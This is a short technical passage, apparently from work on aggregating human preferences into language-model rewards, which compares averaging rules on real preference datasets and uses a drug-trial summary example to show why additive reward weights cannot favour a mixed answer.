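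In three datasets of real preferences, people wanted such similar things that even the ordinary average met the standard. The angular mean did substantially better only on data selected for more disagreement. A rule that could adapt to each batch did better still, so requiring one fixed set of weights worsens results.

A proportional ranking also doesn't guarantee proportional answers, because a language model trained to maximize a reward gives only the top-ranked answer. A single reward can make a mixed summary of the drug trial the top answer, as diminishing credit does, but a plain sum of weights can't if it weights the three cost facts equally and the three side effects equally. If a cost fact weighs more than a side effect, the best text has three cost facts, and if a side effect weighs more, it has three side effects. If they weigh the same, all the combinations tie. The mixed summary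 is the clear winner only if the value of H1 depends on what else the text contains.
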